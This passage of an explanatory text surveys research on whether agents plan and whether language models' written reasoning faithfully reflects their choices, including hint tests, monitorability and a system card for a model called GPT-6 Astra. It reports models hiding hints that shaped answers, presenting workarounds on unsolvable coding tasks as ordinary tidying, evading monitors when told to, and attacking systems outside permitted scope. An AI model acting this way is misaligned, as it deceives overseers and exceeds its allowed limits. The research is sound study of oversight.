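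This analysis required a team of researchers to inspect one network at length, whereas a deployed tree supplies a complete path for every action with almost no extra effort. Sokoban also suits the method unusually well, because the network's channels have the same layout as the board, and "a box will leave this square to the right" is an obvious concept to look for. Four more networks of the same design developed similar channels. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a Sokoban agent with a different kind of network, but they leave open whether agents in general learn to plan.

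The earlier paper *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied a network that steers towards cheese in a maze, and found 11 channels that seemed to track where the cheese was. Editing one of them could send the agent to other squares. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave the path to the chosen square an average normalised probability of 0.647, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must also have tracked it in ways the researchers hadn't found.

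This kind of evidence bears on goals more directly than a path does. For an agent such as the one in CoinRun, finding which object's representation steers the agent might distinguish two goals that always coincided in training. A partial set of channels can show that the agent follows the cheese, but can't rule out that it also follows something else.

A more recent study, of language models rather than game-playing agents, shows why the intervention is needed. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) used probes to predict, from a model's activations at the end of a prompt, which animal it would name in its next sentence. The probes scored near 0.6 out of 1 for two models and below 0.5 for the others, which could mean that the first two had already chosen the animal. The researchers then replaced the activations at the end of one prompt with those from another prompt that had led to a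 different animal, though they couldn't do this for one of the two models. The results didn't support a causal role for what the probes had found, and the researchers think it unlikely that the models were planning. The test doesn't rule out a plan spread over several places, because such a plan could have survived the replacement.

### Language models that write out their reasons

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the text so far, and each action adds another word or part of a word. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many of these models to write out their reasoning, known as a *chain of thought*, before they answer. If these texts faithfully describe how the models reach their answers, some neural policies explain their choices and goals in plain English.

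A model writes its reasoning before the answer and can read it while answering, so this text, unlike an explanation produced afterwards, may be part of the process that leads to the answer. According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a model's internal reasoning is hard to interpret directly, so researchers mostly look for contradictions between what the model writes and how it behaves.

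The most common test plants a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Choose a wrong answer at random, and ask again with a hint that points to it.
3. Keep the case if the model switches to the hinted answer, since the hint then probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

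The share of kept cases that pass the last check is the *disclosure rate*. The design comes from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025). By Young's account, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, and that reasoning that didn't mention the hint tended to be longer. When they trained models in settings that rewarded exploiting a hint, the models learned to exploit it but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

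Young's own rates are higher, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with 69.7% overall. Model size made little difference. The table covers the 10,276 cases where a written hint changed the answer. For the fourth column, a language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The last column comes from a search for telltale phrases, and a panel of three language models judged the cases where the search found none.

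| Hint | What the prompt says | Cases | Disclosed, by the judge | Disclosed, by phrases and panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Authority | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question contain an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
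| Stolen key | The answer comes from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the judge decided that it did not present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. Someone who reads "the professor says C, but let me work it out" and then finds a derivation of C would think that the model had reached C independently. It probably hadn't, since in the hint test the model chose a different answer when the prompt didn't mention a professor.

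DeepSeek-R1 disclosed 39% of hints in one study and 74.8% in the other. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. A disclosure rate therefore depends on the model, the hint and the judge, and shouldn't be read as a general measure of a model's honesty. Young also reports that Cornish and Rogers found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

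Models disclose hints less often in their final answers than in their reasoning, so the many users who see only the answer often get no warning. Young's keyword search found some acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For one of OpenAI's models, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint and then suppress it. That may read too much into the gap, because answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning anyway.

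### Unfaithful reasoning without planted hints

A planted hint creates an artificial situation with a single known cause, so it may not represent ordinary use. Other tests need no hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes an earlier finding that models sometimes answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", with reasoning for each. At least one of those answers must be wrong, and a tendency to say yes explains the pair better than either chain of reasoning does. The paper's own experiments changed details of a prompt to see which ones altered the model's behaviour. They found many more unfaithful cases, and some in which the reasoning contained nothing false but omitted so much that a reader couldn't have predicted the action from it. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internals, gave no improvement when the researchers repeated their evaluation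 on a model that writes out its reasoning.

*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers across datasets and models, so users can't rely on checking answers to detect unfaithful reasoning. It also found that answers that depended more on steps that should have been irrelevant tended to be less certain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) argues that written reasoning can deteriorate in several ways and no single test detects them all, so developers should publish results from a set of tests instead of one score.

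Some researchers reply that faithfulness is too strict a standard. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be very informative even if it doesn't mirror the computation, provided it reveals the behaviour people are worried about. This weaker property is called *monitorability*, the extent to which someone reading the text can tell what the model did. Monitorability is a reasonable standard for catching misconduct, but a monitorable text isn't necessarily an explanation, because it might show that a model cheated without showing why.

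### GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability can also decline from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of its language model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reported that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra carries out a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what Astra did. In some tests, the testers add something, such as a hint, and ask the monitor whether it influenced Astra's answer. In others, the monitor has to work out which steps Astra took, or whether Astra exploited a flaw in the scoring. The monitor sees only Astra's reasoning, only its actions and answers, or everything.

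When the monitor saw only the reasoning, it did worse on Astra than on Sol at most reasoning lengths. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less and more often writing nothing or almost nothing. Astra can also do far more than earlier models without written reasoning, so it relies less on the text. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the monitor compared longer texts of equal length.

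The gap did not close in two tests, where the testers' change shifted Astra's answers but its reasoning contained what OpenAI calls "an independent-looking rationale", the same failure as in the derivation of C. In a set of coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol wrote more openly that it was bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

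When only the actions and answers were used, the result was reversed, with Astra scoring higher than Sol. In two of the tests, Astra scored higher because its final answers mentioned the testers' change more often, which is a real improvement. In another, both models leaked confidential figures, and the monitor caught Astra more easily only because Astra hid them less skilfully.

OpenAI also tested Astra with instructions to evade its monitors, and it sometimes succeeded. The company stresses that its worries about evasion come largely from these tests, and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. But the decline in the ordinary tests appeared without such instructions. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning it needs inside unrelated text, so its written reasoning should be most informative on tasks it can't do without writing. There will be fewer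 such tasks as models become able to do more without writing.

### Naming a goal without following it

Suppose a language model plays on the four-cell grid and has to write a sentence before each move. In the top-left cell it writes, "I'll go right so that I can go down to the goal next", and moves right. The sentence gives a purpose for the move, and the route it describes does lead to the goal. But the model might have written the same sentence and moved right only because it usually moves right, or because the prompt listed "right" first.

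If the reward depends only on the moves, training doesn't prevent a model from writing false reasons for them, because the reward is the same whether or not the written reason describes what produced the move. The model has also learned from human writing, in which people give sensible purposes for sensible actions, so it can supply a plausible goal for almost anything it does. A CoinRun agent with this ability could write "I'm going for the coin" while running past the coin.

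The decision path in a deployed tree faithfully shows how the choice was made but leaves out the goal. A written reason names the goal, but it may have had no part in the choice. Even when a model states a rule accurately, it may not follow it. The UK AI Security Institute examined a set of runs from simulated security exercises in which Astra was especially likely to attack systems outside the permitted scope. According to OpenAI's account, Astra considered the scope in its reasoning in every one of these runs and still often went outside it.

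Interventions can test a stated goal much as they test a probe. A researcher can move the goal to the bottom-left cell and see whether the model's move changes along with its sentence, or edit the sentence and see whether the move changes. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues edited the written reasoning of Claude models, cutting it short or inserting mistakes before the models answered. Young reports that the effect on the answers varied substantially by task. The written reasons helped determine the answer in some tasks, but in others the model would have given much the same answer whatever the text said.
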